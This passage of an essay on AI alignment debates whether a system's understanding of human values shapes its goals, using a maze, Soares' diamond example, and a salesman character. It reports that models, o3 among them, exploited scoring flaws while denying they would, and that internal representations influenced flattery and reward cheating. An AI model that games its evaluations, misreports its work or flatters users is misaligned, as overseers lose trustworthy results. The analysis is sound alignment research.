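The critic treats an agent's goal as a sign inside the agent, which gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. Suppose an agent learns to reach a yellow cheese in a maze, and then someone changes the cheese to white. If the agent learned to seek yellow things, it will ignore the cheese. A much more intelligent agent would understand that the maze is part of a computer game, and that someone could recreate the yellow cheese by changing the program. The critic concludes that this agent's more complex picture of the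 world makes its goal more complex too.

An AI trained on human texts would also learn words such as "should" and the values people attach to them. The critic therefore expects the AI's goals to correlate at least somewhat with human goals, with exceptions.

To have a goal, an agent needs the concepts that goal involves. A tick can't aim to protect mammals because it has no concept of them, and a program with no concept of a promise can't try to keep one for its own sake. But better concepts also make bad goals possible. A system that understands promises could aim to keep them, to make people believe it keeps them, or to break them whenever that benefits it.

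One objection is that an agent can understand a goal more richly without its goal changing. A child and a chemist may both want sugar, and safety depends on whether they take it, not on how they think of it. Another objector asked in which direction greater intelligence would change an agent's goals. The critic couldn't name one, and said only that agents with similar intelligence and surroundings would tend towards similar goals. The claim about human culture is thus a statistical prediction. The argument about signs doesn't establish it, because a swindler also learns the word "should" from other people and still cheats them.

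Better concepts can break a goal that worked before. Soares imagines a system whose programmers want it to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The system then develops a better theory of physics that describes everything in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons. If its goal is still defined in terms of atoms as basic objects, the system finds none in the new theory, and every outcome it considers likely seems equally worthless. Its choices then depend on the tiny probability that the new theory is wrong and basic carbon atoms exist. People would identify carbon with nuclei that have six protons, but programmers would have to design the system to do the same.

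A language model's concept of harm could change in a similar way as the model learned more. It might learn to distinguish several things it had grouped together as harm, and its choices would not necessarily then depend on the ones people care about.

### Simple goals

If a system already has a concept of what people want, a good goal might be very short, because it could point to that concept instead of listing everything people value. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in a footnote, where they say that giving an AI all of humanity's values is no harder than giving it a goal that points at people and at what those people are trying to do. They think humanity could in principle solve this one day, but not with current training methods.

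A short pointer to a value leaves much of the goal unspecified. *If Anyone Builds It* gives several versions of an AI that wants free people to get what they want. One grants every wish without safeguards, until somebody wishes for everyone's death. Another enforces the values of the 2020s forever. A third counts nematodes as people and builds a paradise for them. To exclude such cases, the goal has to point to the right ideas of a person and of wanting, and people disagree about both.

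Bensinger gives another reason why a system might learn about values more easily than it adopts them. A system that reasons badly will make mistakes about many subjects, and its failed predictions will reveal them. A system that cares about the wrong things can still predict the movements of planets and prices just as well. A reader replied that training can correct anything developers include in the loss, so if half of the training examples reward acting well, wrong preferences will increase the loss as much as wrong beliefs about the world.

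The reply is correct for any difference that affects the rewards. In the workshop, rewarding the choice of normal shifts would penalise the program whose only goal is chairs. But the program whose goal is approval and the one whose goal is health would earn identical rewards until somebody included a case like the glue. Even then, developers who didn't know the glue was harmful might reward the wrong program.

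The program that training produces would depend on which kinds of goal training favours. Even if the good goal is simple to describe, training may not favour it, because the goal of gaining approval may be just as simple.

### Acting out a character

The workshop program has separate parts for predicting and choosing. A language model acting as an agent may do both at once, because the text it produces can also be a command to a computer or a message to a customer. Its knowledge of people then affects its actions through the character whose words it predicts.

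Suppose a base model is continuing a salesman's letter, and its internal state so far corresponds to a probability of 0.7 that he is honest and 0.3 that he is a swindler. The next sentence tells the customer not to bother reading the contract, which a swindler is four times as likely to write. The probability that the salesman is honest falls to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 1}{0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 4} \approx 0.37$$

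If the model predicts well, more of the promises later in the letter will be ones the writer doesn't mean to keep. The letter has become less honest even though the model's understanding of promises hasn't changed.

Post-training and instructions can make a model far more likely to play a caring character. If the model then controls a company's refunds, its choices may depend on whether customers have been treated fairly, at least while it plays that character. The model's origin as a predictor seems a poor reason to deny that it cares about fairness at all. But an unusual request or a long conversation might bring out a different character who handles the same refunds dishonestly.

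One participant in the dispute over GPT-4 suggested that current language models do care about our preferences, and that the important question is whether powerful ones will care robustly. In his sense, a model cares robustly if it has no competing goals, such as accurate prediction, and if its concern extends correctly to new cases and holds up when the model searches much harder for ways to achieve its goals. The question of robustness seems better than the question of whether the model itself cares or only the character it plays.

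### What would count as evidence

Another participant asked Yudkowsky how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having any. Developers trained it to predict, but we can't tell from that alone what determines its choices. One person replied that a language model only produces probabilities, and a programmer decides what to do with them. But the same argument would seem to show that brains have no preferences, since a brain only produces signals to muscles and glands. The person who replied would accept that an exact simulation of a human brain had preferences. That standard is safe, but it can't help us judge a system built in another way.

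The workshop example may also misdescribe how language models work, because it assumes that an agent compares plans and picks the one with the highest score. Training might instead shape an agent so that removing the guards never comes up as an option. Such an agent could be reliable in familiar situations without anything like a weight on approval, but its behavior in unfamiliar ones would be hard to predict.

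Some evidence suggests that models can describe what people want and then act otherwise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and other models sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The models could explain why such behaviour was undesirable and claimed they wouldn't do it, but they did it anyway. They were therefore not completely ignorant of what their developers wanted, though this doesn't show that they considered those wishes while programming and decided to ignore them. Their knowledge may have had little influence on how they programmed because their training had rewarded high scores.

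Other evidence shows that representations of values and emotions can affect what models do. In *BACH-V*, steering along a value's direction changed which option a model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues found that representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced its preferences and how often it flattered users or earned rewards by cheating. But neither finding shows that a model cares about people for their own sake, because the program whose only goal was to make chairs also used its predictions of approval to choose a plan once the workers could refuse.

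A better test would give an agent real tools and, as in the workshop example, vary whether the people affected could refuse a plan. Some harms would be noticeable to them at the time, and others would appear only years later. Researchers could also weaken the agent's internal representation of harm to the workers while leaving its prediction of their approval intact. If the agent avoided the glue before this change and chose it afterwards, its earlier choice would have depended on the harm itself. If it chose the glue from the start, researchers could ask it what the fumes would do to the workers, and a correct answer would show that it hadn't chosen the glue out of ignorance.
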